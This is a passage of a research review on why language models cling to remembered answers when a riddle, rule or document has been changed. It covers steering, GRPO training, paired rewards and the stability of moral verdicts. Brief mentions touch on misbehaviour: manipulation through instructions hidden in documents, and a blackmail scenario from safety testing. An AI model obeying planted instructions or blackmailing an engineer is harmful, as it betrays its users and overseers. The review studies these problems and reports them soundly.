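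The researchers counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with steering and 95% with the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the standard instruction-tuned model, which had never trained on the task. That model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. This suggests that fine-tuning revealed a mechanism the model already had. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, though each model family needed its own direction.

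The direction carried over to other datasets better than the memory head that Yu and colleagues studied. One of these datasets is closer to an altered puzzle. The context states that 5 = 9, and the question asks for (5 + 1) ÷ 2. Stored knowledge gives 3, while the context gives (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5. The model has to use the changed number in a calculation, so it cannot copy the answer.

Both fine-tuning and steering worked less well on such questions. The models generally did better when the context stated the final answer, as in "(5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 7", than when it changed only one step. So the direction seems to affect which of two available answers the model gives more than how well it reasons from a changed premise. Someone also has to choose the setting for each task, and Minder and colleagues leave it to future work to have the model choose.

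### The cost of obeying the text

In May 2024 a search engine displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke on a forum, and the answer was faithful to that page. Pham Van and Tran use this case to show what can go wrong when a model relies on its documents. A model that always followed the context would give such answers more often and would be easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in a document.

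Whether it pays to follow the context depends on how often the context is right. Pham Van and Tran score a method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. If a share π of the documents is right, a method with a fixed policy has the score

π × score with right documents + (1 − π) × score with wrong documents.

For a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, methods that followed the context scored between 64 and 72 with right documents and between −57 and −74 with wrong ones. The model scored about −1 when it ignored the documents. With scores of 65 and −65, following the documents is better than ignoring them only if roughly half or more of them are right. No fixed policy scored well with both right and wrong documents. In the study's own system, the developer states π, and the model writes down what it knows before it answers, then weighs that knowledge against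 the documents according to π. This system scored 45.3 across the whole test, against 29.4 for the best alternative, but did not help on questions where the model lacked the knowledge.

Pushing a model harder to rely on the documents it is given can cause other errors, even when the documents are right. Zhang and colleagues sorted a model's mistakes into those where it stuck to its stored knowledge and those where it took the wrong information from the passage. On one dataset, a decoding method that favours the context reduced the first kind from 13.6% to 7.3% but raised the second from 5.2% to 14.3%, so the total rose from 18.8% to 21.6%. On the other dataset, the total rose from 23.5% to 25.4%.

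Whether a model should rely on the text or its memory also depends on the task. Sun and colleagues found that a conflict between the two hardly mattered when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But plausible false passages misled GPT-5.2 badly when it was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, and a method that makes models rely more on the text would probably make this worse.

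Sun and colleagues saw this with a milder intervention, adding to the passage an explanation of why it conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. The explanation helped when the model was supposed to follow the passage and hurt when it was supposed to use that knowledge. Repeating the passage several times helped at least as much and did less harm, although the remaining errors tended to match whatever the text repeated most.

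Some tasks require a model to use both the text and what it remembers. In one, the model received two contradictory passages and had to explain both views. A model that follows only the text cannot do this well, because the text does not settle the question. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 when the false passage was implausible and 59.7 when it was plausible.

Grading is another awkward case. A passage about toothache recommended sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil, and a model repeated the advice as the task required. GPT-4o had to judge whether this response agreed with a reference answer, which said only that home treatment was possible. It marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions, which is fair for a grader, though the same reaction would be welcome in a medical assistant.

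### What changes with an altered riddle

False documents are less of a worry with riddles, because the person who writes an altered riddle decides what is true in it. The text is right unless it contains a misprint. Pham Van and Tran's π then becomes the share of odd details that users intended. A developer who knew this share could use it to set the strength of a correction. The share will differ between a puzzle forum and a hospital, and nobody seems to have measured it.

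The harder problem for context-aware decoding is that a riddle has no separate passage to remove. MemoTrap avoids this because the instruction about the ending is separate from the opening of the proverb, so the run without context can omit it. In the surgeon riddle, that run would have to omit only the words that make the surgeon the boy's father, and someone who can mark those words already knows which detail matters. A program could remove each clause in turn and see which removal changes the probabilities most, but this would need many more runs, and some puzzles, such as the chameleon puzzle without its numbers, make no sense with a clause missing.

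A remembered solution also takes many words to write out, and in context-aware decoding both runs include everything the model has written so far. If the model has already named the Tower of Hanoi and begun the usual solution, that text appears in both runs, so the subtraction does little to remove its influence. Context-aware decoding should therefore help most when the answer comes at once, as with the last word of a proverb. It looks less useful for the reasoning models that Jang and colleagues studied, which often noted the changed condition and later abandoned it.

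Training and steering do not require anyone to find the changed words, but in most tests so far a model can do well by copying from the text it is given. Copying could be enough for a version of the surgeon riddle that states the answer outright, but not for the chameleon problem, where the model has to drop the remembered solution and still use what it knows about arithmetic. Yamin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models had trouble with this combination, and the weaker arithmetic results of Minder and colleagues suggest the same difficulty.

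It isn't clear that the direction Minder and colleagues found applies to riddles. It separates an answer in the text from an answer in memory, but a model that says "the mother" is also using the text, which triggered the remembered solution. One could test this with fairly little compute by running minimal pairs through an open model at several settings of c and scoring both the original and changed versions. The originals need to be included because a strong push towards the literal text might cause errors on them, as happened when Gemini 2.0 Pro was assured that the question was correct.

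Zhang and colleagues' method may suit riddles better than any of these, though they tested it only on questions with documents. Their model first writes down relevant facts from memory, then finds the parts of the passage that deal with the same facts, and reasons about any differences before it answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 79.9% on one dataset and from 69.5% to 86.3% on the other, well above the results for context-aware decoding. For a riddle, the model would write out the version it remembers and compare it with the question. Writing out the remembered solution lets the model check it, but also puts that solution into the text the model will continue from.

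## Does reinforcement learning make a model readier to drop a habit?

In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a good response itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning and preference training give it one to learn from. If the familiar answer usually earns the reward, reinforcement learning might make the model more likely to give that answer even when a changed detail makes it wrong. But the model also earns a reward for dropping the familiar answer in those cases, so reinforcement learning might instead make it more responsive to changed details.

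Earlier results are mixed. Reinforcement learning helped Chu and colleagues' model follow new card values, but Lin and colleagues mostly got better results from supervised fine-tuning with varied rules and worked reasoning. Reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning, often overrode the changed conditions in ReasoningTrap.

### Learning from groups of attempts

Most of the experiments here use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program or another model scores each one. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the group's scores.

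Suppose a model attempts the altered surgeon riddle eight times and correctly answers "his father" twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. The two right answers have an advantage of +0.75 and the six wrong ones have −0.25, so the model shifts towards "his father". But if all eight answers are "his mother", every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. The same is true if all eight are right.

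If each attempt has a chance q of being right, a group of N attempts contains at least one right answer with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

In a group of eight answers, the chance that at least one is right is 34% if the model is right one time in 20, but 0.8% if it is right one time in 1,000.

### A key that usually works

Nobody knows exactly how strong a commercial model's habits are, so it is hard to say when the model should drop one. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on a text game they had designed.

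In the game, obstacles such as a locked chest block the way out of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. The key opens a normal chest 80% of the time. On a few changed chests, the key never works but the other tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed attempt always produces the word "nothing", so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed chest.

If a share v of chests has changed, an ideal player who has seen the key fail k times should believe that this one has changed with probability

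belief = v ÷ (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k).

The 0.2 is the chance that the key fails on a normal chest. With v = 5%, one failure raises the belief in a change to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), which is 21%. A second failure raises it to 57% and a third to 87%. This is the same as the earlier calculation with odds, where the prior odds are 19 to 1 against a change and each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five.

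With one try left, the hammer works with a probability equal to the player's belief that the lock has changed, and the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − belief). The hammer is the better choice once the belief passes about 44%. For a lock that changes 5% of the time, the best player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

The models learned from 9 million games played by a program that switched tools as often as the probability it assigned to a switch being needed, so after two failures it used the hammer 57% of the time. The trained models closely matched this, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

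Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then used GRPO to reward the models for leaving the room within a limited number of moves. After one failure, when the key is still the better choice, the hammer's probability fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. When locks change 30% of the time, the hammer is the better choice after a single failure, and its probability rose from 67% to 84%. Reinforcement learning therefore moved the models towards the better choice, whether that meant keeping the key or switching to the hammer, rather than making them more or less ready to switch in general. It closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best possible play.

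### When the right action is rare

These models already used the hammer fairly often at the right moments. In a second set of experiments, most of the training games came from a program that switched to the hammer only after the key had failed four times, which was too late to help. This let Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues control how often the games showed a switch after two failures, from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000.

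At one in 23, nine of ten training runs with small groups learned to switch. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and reinforcement learning cut the already small probability the model gave the hammer by a quarter to a half. The models almost never tried the hammer, so they rarely earned a reward for it, while the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

The model learned to switch tools for none of the nine obstacles tested in 138 of 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model seems to have learned a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one fails, though the researchers have not looked inside the models to confirm this.

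Whether a run would learn to switch could be predicted before training from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins. The chance of learning to switch was 10% with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

The number of successful attempts was a worse predictor, because a second success in the same group adds little. Nine of ten runs succeeded when 102,400 attempts were split into groups of 4 or 16, but only one did when they were split into groups of 256.

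More attempts also helped. When the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions in the training games, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times the usual number of attempts, almost exactly as predicted. One long run succeeded for nine of ten models, but splitting the same number of attempts into eight runs, each starting from the original model, produced at least one success for only three of ten.

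The figure of 35 successful groups depends on the training set-up. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many. But across 13 set-ups and 910 runs, the number of successful groups always predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems. The models were tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and the game tested only one kind of habit. The researchers looked at OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on real text, but it won only 60% of ordinary games, so they could not train it in the same way.

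### What this means for altered riddles

A developer who wants to use reinforcement learning on variants should first measure how often the model already solves each one. If the threshold of 35 applied, a variant type solved one time in 20 would need roughly 100 groups of eight attempts. A type solved one time in 1,000 would need about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts. The true numbers will differ, but the number of attempts needed rises steeply as successes become rarer.

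Average scores can hide this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.6% of the riddle variants correctly in the test by Fascendini and colleagues. If it had about a one in three chance on every riddle, most groups would contain both right and wrong answers, and the model could learn from them. If it always solved a third of the riddles and never solved the rest, every group would be all right or all wrong, and the model would learn nothing from them. Fascendini and colleagues asked each question ten times, so their data could show which description is closer.

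The mix of problems also matters. A group of attempts at a variant that all fail does not by itself strengthen the familiar answer, but a developer will normally train on the original problems too, where that answer is correct and gets rewarded. The key-and-chest result suggests that if correct answers to variants are rare enough, training on the originals will make them even rarer.

Learning may also carry over less well between variants than it did between chests. Every obstacle in the game called for trying the other tool. The altered surgeon riddle, the chameleon puzzle and the transfusion case have little in common except that a detail has changed. A model might need many successes on each type before it learned to look for changes in general.

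One possible remedy is to make the right answer more common before reinforcement learning starts. Supervised fine-tuning on a few solved variants could do this, as could a prompt that points out the change. Disguised versions might also help, since Malek and colleagues found that models solve these more often.

### When more right answers did not help

One experiment with such a warm start had a discouraging result. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways and tested it on passages that contradicted facts it had already learned. They counted only responses that gave either the passage's answer or the learned one, and the starting model gave the passage's answer in 55.8% of these.

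| Training | Followed the passage (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8 |
| GRPO, rewarding right answers to ordinary questions | 56.9 |
| GRPO, rewarding the passage's answer in conflicts | 56.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, mostly on conflicts | 62.0 |
| Preference training on conflicts | 64.6 |

The other three versions of GRPO scored between 56.3% and 59.5%. GRPO did improve what it rewarded, raising the model's score on ordinary questions from 44.2 to 56.3, but this hardly affected how the model handled conflicts. Gupta and Gupta then used supervised fine-tuning to make the passage's answer appear in more of the model's attempts. Adding GRPO after that raised the result by only 0.1 points.

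This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning works once the right answer is common enough. Successful groups may be necessary but not sufficient. Four of the five versions of GRPO trained on ordinary questions, where a model can earn the reward without overriding its memory. The fifth rewarded the model for giving the passage's answer when it conflicted with the model's memory, which is closer to training on variants. But the researchers ran that version only once, and single runs in the chest game were unreliable near the threshold.

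Preference training may have worked better because it does not depend on the model finding the right answer by itself. On new questions of the same kind as its training data, it raised the passage-following rate from 58.6% to 96.4%, and it had similarly large effects on four other models. On the different set of questions in the table, the gain was much smaller, about 9 points. The training also made some models worse at ordinary questions. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, lost 9.5 points.

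Gupta and Gupta also found a direction inside the model, much like the one Minder and colleagues described, that affected whether it followed the passage. Adding to the model's internal numbers along this direction before preference training produced 35% of the gain that the training gave. Subtracting along it in the trained model removed most of the gain. The training seems largely to have strengthened an ability the model already had.

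Reinforcement learning may change even less inside a model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues trained the same base models on the same data with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the base model's internal features, and its benefits carried over better to other tasks. Keeping those features helps a model keep its general abilities, but it might also help it keep its habits. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning triggered models to recall memorised answers when test questions had leaked into the training data and the rewards did not reflect correctness.

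### Changed rules after reinforcement learning

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether models trained with GRPO on maths problems could follow an altered mathematical rule. Qwen2.5-7B solved 74.8% of ordinary problems but only 41.2% of the altered ones. The 3B model solved 64.2% and 36.0%, respectively.

In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the model has to calculate (3x − 2) ÷ (x − 2) for x = 0. Under this rule, 3x − 2 is 3 × (0 − 2), or −6, and x − 2 is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first and answered 1. Another problem changes how to count the divisors of 12. The usual method adds one to each exponent in 12 = 2² × 3¹ and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The changed method adds them instead, which gives 5, but the model still answered 6.

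Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable, so bad questions probably explain only a little of the drop. But Chen and colleagues do not report how the models did on the altered problems before reinforcement learning. This training did not remove the habit, but the result does not show whether it caused, strengthened or weakened it.

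Another of their tests does compare the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after reinforcement learning on 2,000 similar maths problems. Its accuracy rose by 7.25 points on the test problems most like the training problems and fell by 2.5 points on the least similar ones. Each test set had only 80 problems, so the loss is uncertain, but the benefit clearly shrank as the problems became less familiar.

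### Walls that do not stop you

The puzzle game *Baba Is You* is a natural test of changed rules because its rules are part of the level. Word blocks form sentences such as "WALL IS STOP", and the player can push the blocks to change the rules. If the blocks form "WALL IS YOU", the player controls the walls.

In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made game levels with familiar rules, levels with rules that contradict common sense (such as "LAVA IS SAFE") and levels where the player has to change the rules along the way. The models either chose moves directly or wrote a program to solve the level. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

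| Player | Familiar rules | Contrary rules | Rules that change during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, choosing moves | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing code | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing moves | 57.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing code | 68.9 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 88.9 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
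| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on paired rules | 93.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 |

People also did worse with contrary rules, so those levels may be somewhat harder, but the models' scores fell much further. In a separate test on open models, Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the move the rules required and the move common sense suggested. When they described the rules in ordinary language, larger models in all three families leaned more towards the common-sense move. When they wrote the same rules as code, larger models did better. Perhaps the word "lava" brings up fewer associations with danger when it is a name in a program.

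Their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, uses supervised fine-tuning on about 600 paired examples. Each pair has the same map but contradictory rules, such as "WALL IS STOP" and "WALL IS PASS", so the model cannot get both right by relying on what walls usually do. The model learns to write a program that computes each move's effect under the current rules, and an ordinary search program then finds a solution. The pairs added 15.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on levels with contrary rules, but only 4.4 on familiar ones.

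The comparison with Gemini and Claude is less fair, because the small model had trained on levels of the same kind and had the help of a search program. Still, the gap between the last two rows suggests that pairing contradictory examples makes a difference. Xu and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, but it can use such pairs too.

### Rewarding two versions of a prompt together

Ordinary GRPO compares a model's attempts at a prompt only with each other, not with attempts at a slightly different prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that training this way can make a model respond more to details that should not matter.

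The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a person's race or gender. Someone who asks how to save money should get equally good advice in both versions. Training was guided by a reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of responses. It scored the same response about 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This bias does no harm in GRPO, because every attempt in a group gets the extra 0.24, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average score.

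However, the reward model also scored responses slightly higher under the prompt they had been written for, by an average of 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Some attempts are more tailored to the person than others, so this bonus does not cancel out. GRPO therefore taught the model to tailor its responses, and the differences between the two versions grew during training.

Demir and colleagues tried four ways to connect the two prompts:

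- **Response Matching** penalises differences between the next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" and "she".
- **Reward Symmetrization** scores each response under both prompts, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", and averages the scores. A response that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it still beats one that scores 5 under both.
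- **Reward Expectation Matching** penalises a difference between the average scores of the two groups of responses.
- **Transformed Reward Expectation Matching** makes the same comparison, but scores both groups under the same prompt.

The last method is meant to fix a problem with the third. Suppose the model gives equally good advice to a man and a woman, but the reward model adds 0.24 to every score under the man's prompt. Reward Expectation Matching sees a gap of 0.24 and pushes the man's responses down and the woman's up, although nothing is wrong with either. The transformed version first rewrites the man's responses to refer to a woman and scores them under the woman's prompt, next to the responses written for her. The extra 0.24 then plays no part. It repeats this under the man's prompt and penalises both gaps:

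penalty = ½ × (gap under the woman's prompt)² + ½ × (gap under the man's prompt)².

In training, this penalty slightly adjusts the reward for each attempt. If one group scores higher on average, its best attempts lose some reward and the other group's best attempts gain some. A model could in principle close the gap by giving worse advice to everyone, but it is still rewarded for quality, and all the methods ended with similar quality scores on prompts that mentioned no person.

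After 1,000 training steps, three other language models scored the responses on four criteria: the substance of the advice, its tone, assumptions about the person's abilities, and unnecessary remarks about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four, and the transformed method had the highest overall score. Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse on free responses, which often began alike and then diverged. One model trained this way described a male "change management executive" mainly in terms of strategy and a female one in terms of gender inclusion.

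The methods slowed the growth of the differences, but none kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. The judges' individual scores were also noisy, with only fair agreement beyond chance, though the comparisons average over many responses.

### Does the model still respond when the detail matters?

A model could pass these tests by always ignoring race and gender. That would be wrong when a user asks for notable female filmmakers or asks a medical question where sex affects the risk. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each of their 2,582 pairs by whether the detail should change the answer. The detail should change the answer in 379 pairs and should not in 1,737. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either approach seemed reasonable.

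They then trained models on a mixture of prompts, using the paired reward where the detail should not matter and the ordinary reward for the rest. Where the detail should matter, they had the judges score responses on separate criteria that were not used in training. A response could score high for using the detail only if the judge could name a specific claim or recommendation that made it better than a response that ignored the detail. Repeating the person's gender or changing the pronouns did not count.

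On these prompts, ordinary GRPO lowered the judges' overall score during training, while both paired methods tested kept it close to its starting level. All the models used the relevant detail about equally well. This is good evidence that training for invariance does not have to destroy sensitivity.

Results were less encouraging on a multiple-choice test with questions where the right answer treats two groups differently. Accuracy rose under ordinary GRPO and Reward Symmetrization but stayed lower under the transformed method. The method that was best at ignoring irrelevant details was therefore somewhat worse at using relevant ones, at least in this format. With the mixed training, the paired methods also ended with as large a gap between groups on a test of yes-or-no decisions as ordinary GRPO did.

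For riddles, a developer could apply a paired reward to an original and a harmless rewording, which should have the same answer. Applying it to an original and a variant with a different answer could teach the model to miss the change, so somebody has to sort the pairs first. Sorting them is easier than asking users to spot the important detail, because a developer can do it before training and check the labels. But the model would still have to judge new kinds of change by itself, and Demir and colleagues tested only race and gender, the two details they had trained on.

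### Rewarding the right kind of change

*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) rewards a model for recognising which changes matter and which do not. The model sees two versions of a small set of rules and has to report what differs in the outcome. In one example, apprentices may not enter an archive, but anyone on an emergency rescue may, and the second rule overrides the first. Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue, so she may enter. Without the emergency, she may not. Without the override, the two rules conflict and the case has no answer. Adding an irrelevant fact does not change the outcome.

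A program works out every correct answer, so neither people nor language models have to label the pairs. Zhang compared three rewards on small Qwen3 models. Rewarding only a correct report of how the answer changed made the models better at reporting this, but also more likely to claim that something had changed when nothing had. Rewarding only a complete and exact report gave every attempt in many groups the same score, so the models had little to learn from. The third reward gave partial credit, for example for recognising that an edit made no difference or for naming some of its effects. It worked best on several measures, though not all. In the larger model, the exact reward better preserved the basic distinction between types of change.

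Partial credit may help with hard variants for the same reason. If a model never solves the altered chameleon puzzle, a reward for noticing that two colours now have equal numbers would still separate better attempts from worse ones. But the model could learn to mention the change and still give the familiar answer.

Zhang's models also had an easier task than a chatbot does when a user asks an altered riddle. They were given both versions and told to compare them, while the user supplies only the variant. Zhang reports that transferring the skill to new kinds of rule conflict remains an open problem, even when models are given both versions.

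## Do these remedies work on moral and safety scenarios?

Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, such as whether someone should report a colleague, and a program can't work out the answer as it can for who may enter Zhang's archive. Researchers therefore cannot always say that a model got a moral variant wrong, and developers cannot easily label such variants for training.

People also disagree about which details matter. In the chameleon puzzle, the arithmetic depends on the number of purple chameleons but not on the names of the colours. In a dilemma, which details matter is itself a moral question, and two studies from 2026 answer it differently. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) includes emotional tone among the things a model should ignore. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*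 (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) treats vivid descriptions of suffering as morally relevant, because psychologists have found that they change people's judgements. A developer who uses paired prompts to reward steady answers would have to choose between these views before sorting the pairs.

Some cases are much clearer than real dilemmas, so results on them are easier to interpret. In Mount Sinai's transfusion case, the parents never refused the transfusion, so there is no refusal to override, whatever one's view of religious freedom. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks an AI system should blackmail an engineer.

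### The facsimile problem

A model's training text includes most well-known dilemmas and much commentary on them, so the model can give a thoughtful answer by repeating what others have written. Julia Haas and colleagues named this the facsimile problem in a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for evaluating moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

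The roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means giving them for relevant reasons. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of its authors, illustrated the difference to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, with the example of lying to a spouse. This is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. May and his co-authors want researchers to write scenarios that models have not seen, then change relevant and irrelevant details. In the terms used for riddles, this would test both sensitivity and invariance.

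Such tests cannot fully separate reasoning from imitation. A model has probably read about many surprise parties, so it could handle that variant by giving another familiar answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a similar worry, that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. On this view, inconsistency is more informative than consistency. If a model reverses its verdict when only the day of the week changes, the reasons it gave cannot fully explain the verdict. Consistent verdicts are harder to interpret, because the model may have good reasons or may be repeating itself.

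### Adding details that should not matter

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated stories before moral choices. The stories described pleasant things, such as a picnic, or unpleasant ones, such as a foul smell. The model then had to pick one of two actions without explaining its choice. Even on easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 points on average.

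Emotion probably explains only part of that drop. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered Llama's score, and no model scored much more than 10 points lower after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. Much of Llama's drop must have come from putting unrelated text before the question, whatever its tone. Three of the four main models were also very small, and unpleasant stories had no reliable effect on the only large one, GPT-4.1, when it judged other people's behaviour.

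Tennant and colleagues found that larger models gave the same advice about dilemmas whether or not the user also talked about the weather. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In each, a simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. But the weather is an easy distraction to ignore because it doesn't resemble a moral consideration.

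Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used harder distractions, including details that would matter morally in some other situation. They wrote 1,000 cases and asked eight models from 2026 to list the morally relevant features of each, with and without the distractions. They then measured how similar the lists were in meaning, much as Jang and colleagues did with paragraphs of working. On a scale where 1 means identical, the lists for the two versions of a case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69.

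This is encouraging, but Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same vague list every time. The measure may also be too coarse to catch the error in the transfusion case. A list that mentions the parents' refusal could get a high similarity score with one that mentions their consent, because the rest of their content would be much the same, even though that difference decides the case. A model also has to weigh the features it names, and it can list the same considerations twice but weigh them differently each time.

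### Telling the same story differently

In Tennant and colleagues' study, swapping the order of a simulated user's two reasons reversed the model's recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Models gave more weight to whichever reason came last, mainly when the user raised the two in separate messages. Some of the reversals may be random, because the researchers ran each conversation only once, but chance alone would not produce such a consistent preference for the last reason.

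Order might be somewhat relevant because, as Tennant and colleagues note, a user who ends with a reason against acting may be hinting at a preference. As in the misprint objection to altered riddles, the model may be responding to what the user seems to mean. But this is a poor defence of moral advice, because people who ask whether they should do something usually want more than agreement. When users stated their preference outright, the Gemini and GPT models moved towards it by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average, while Claude showed no reliable shift.

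van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault. The researchers then had another model edit the posts, and separately changed how they asked for the verdict. They tried the new ways of asking on a smaller sample.

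| What changed | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Small irrelevant edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5 |
| A remark that invites or deflects blame | 10.8 |
| The post retold in the first or third person, without the forum's usual language | 24.3 |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8 |
| The same instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5 |
| No instructions, so the model gives free advice | 55.0 |

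For comparison, the models failed to give the same verdict three times in a row on 8.3% of unedited posts. So the small edits had no clear effect, but retelling the post had a large one. The last figure is less reliable because another model had to infer a verdict from each piece of advice, and even two people doing this agreed only 66% of the time.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative. The forum's format may also have contributed. Most posts there end with the other person judged at fault, and a model trained on many of them may favor that verdict when a post ends with the forum's usual question. The retold posts dropped that question, and the models' verdicts moved from blaming one person towards blaming everyone or no one. Changing the perspective while keeping the forum's language would show how much of the effect comes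 from perspective and how much from format.

A small edit to a post can change a model's verdict. In one post, a man had tried to nudge his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him. One could defend that change, since a man who is sure of himself may be less considerate than one who asks. It is much harder to defend a verdict that changes when the same instructions are moved to the system prompt.

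Longer reasoning did not make the verdicts much steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the smaller sample to four reasoning models, whose verdicts changed 19.4% of the time. QwQ-32B often reconsidered its answer while reasoning but was the least stable of the four. The models reconsidered most often on posts where verdicts were least stable, so ambiguity may cause both the reconsidering and the changes. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that more reasoning would fix the problem.

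### Changing details that may matter

A model also has to change its advice when something important changes. Tennant and colleagues tested this by having another model invent a new fact that counted against the advice the first model had given. If the model told a hotel guest to expose the hotel's unethical practices, the guest might reply that there was no Wi-Fi and only two hours left. On a scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do), such facts moved the models' judgements about everyday dilemmas by up to 0.66 on average, roughly the distance from "it depends" to "do most of it".

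The changes Sauter and Schirmer tested are harder to judge. They started with 302 dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a moral rule. One kind of variant made the hostages members of the reader's family, another added vivid suffering, such as terrified screams, and a third spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

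The researchers also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, whose answers shifted by amounts similar to the models' but in response to different details. People responded most to family ties (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and stated benefits (8.3). For most models, stated benefits had the largest effect.

It isn't obvious which of these shifts is a mistake. Some philosophers think people may put their own family first, and others think a stranger's life counts just as much. Shifts caused by stating the benefits are odder, because the benefits were mostly implied in the original and someone who judges actions by their results should already have counted them. The survey can't settle these questions, since most people may be wrong, but it does allow a comparison between originals and variants. Sauter and Schirmer list six models, each its developer's closest match to people. Of these,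 GPT-4o Mini agreed with people most often on the originals (65%). OpenHermes, a small model, agreed only 35% of the time, yet its shifts followed people's more closely on two of the three kinds of variant. Agreement on familiar cases is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to changes, although 20 scenarios are too few to rank models with confidence.

One remedy from the work on knowledge conflicts carries over. Sauter and Schirmer found a direction in a model's internal numbers, similar to the one Minder and colleagues used, that makes the model respond more or less to these details. They suggest that a legal AI system might need less of this sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Developers can use the method to control how strongly a model responds, but they still have to decide how strong the response should be. The method also adjusts the response to a whole class of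 details, so it would not by itself help a model tell a good reason to break a rule from a bad one.

### When a safety test looks like a story

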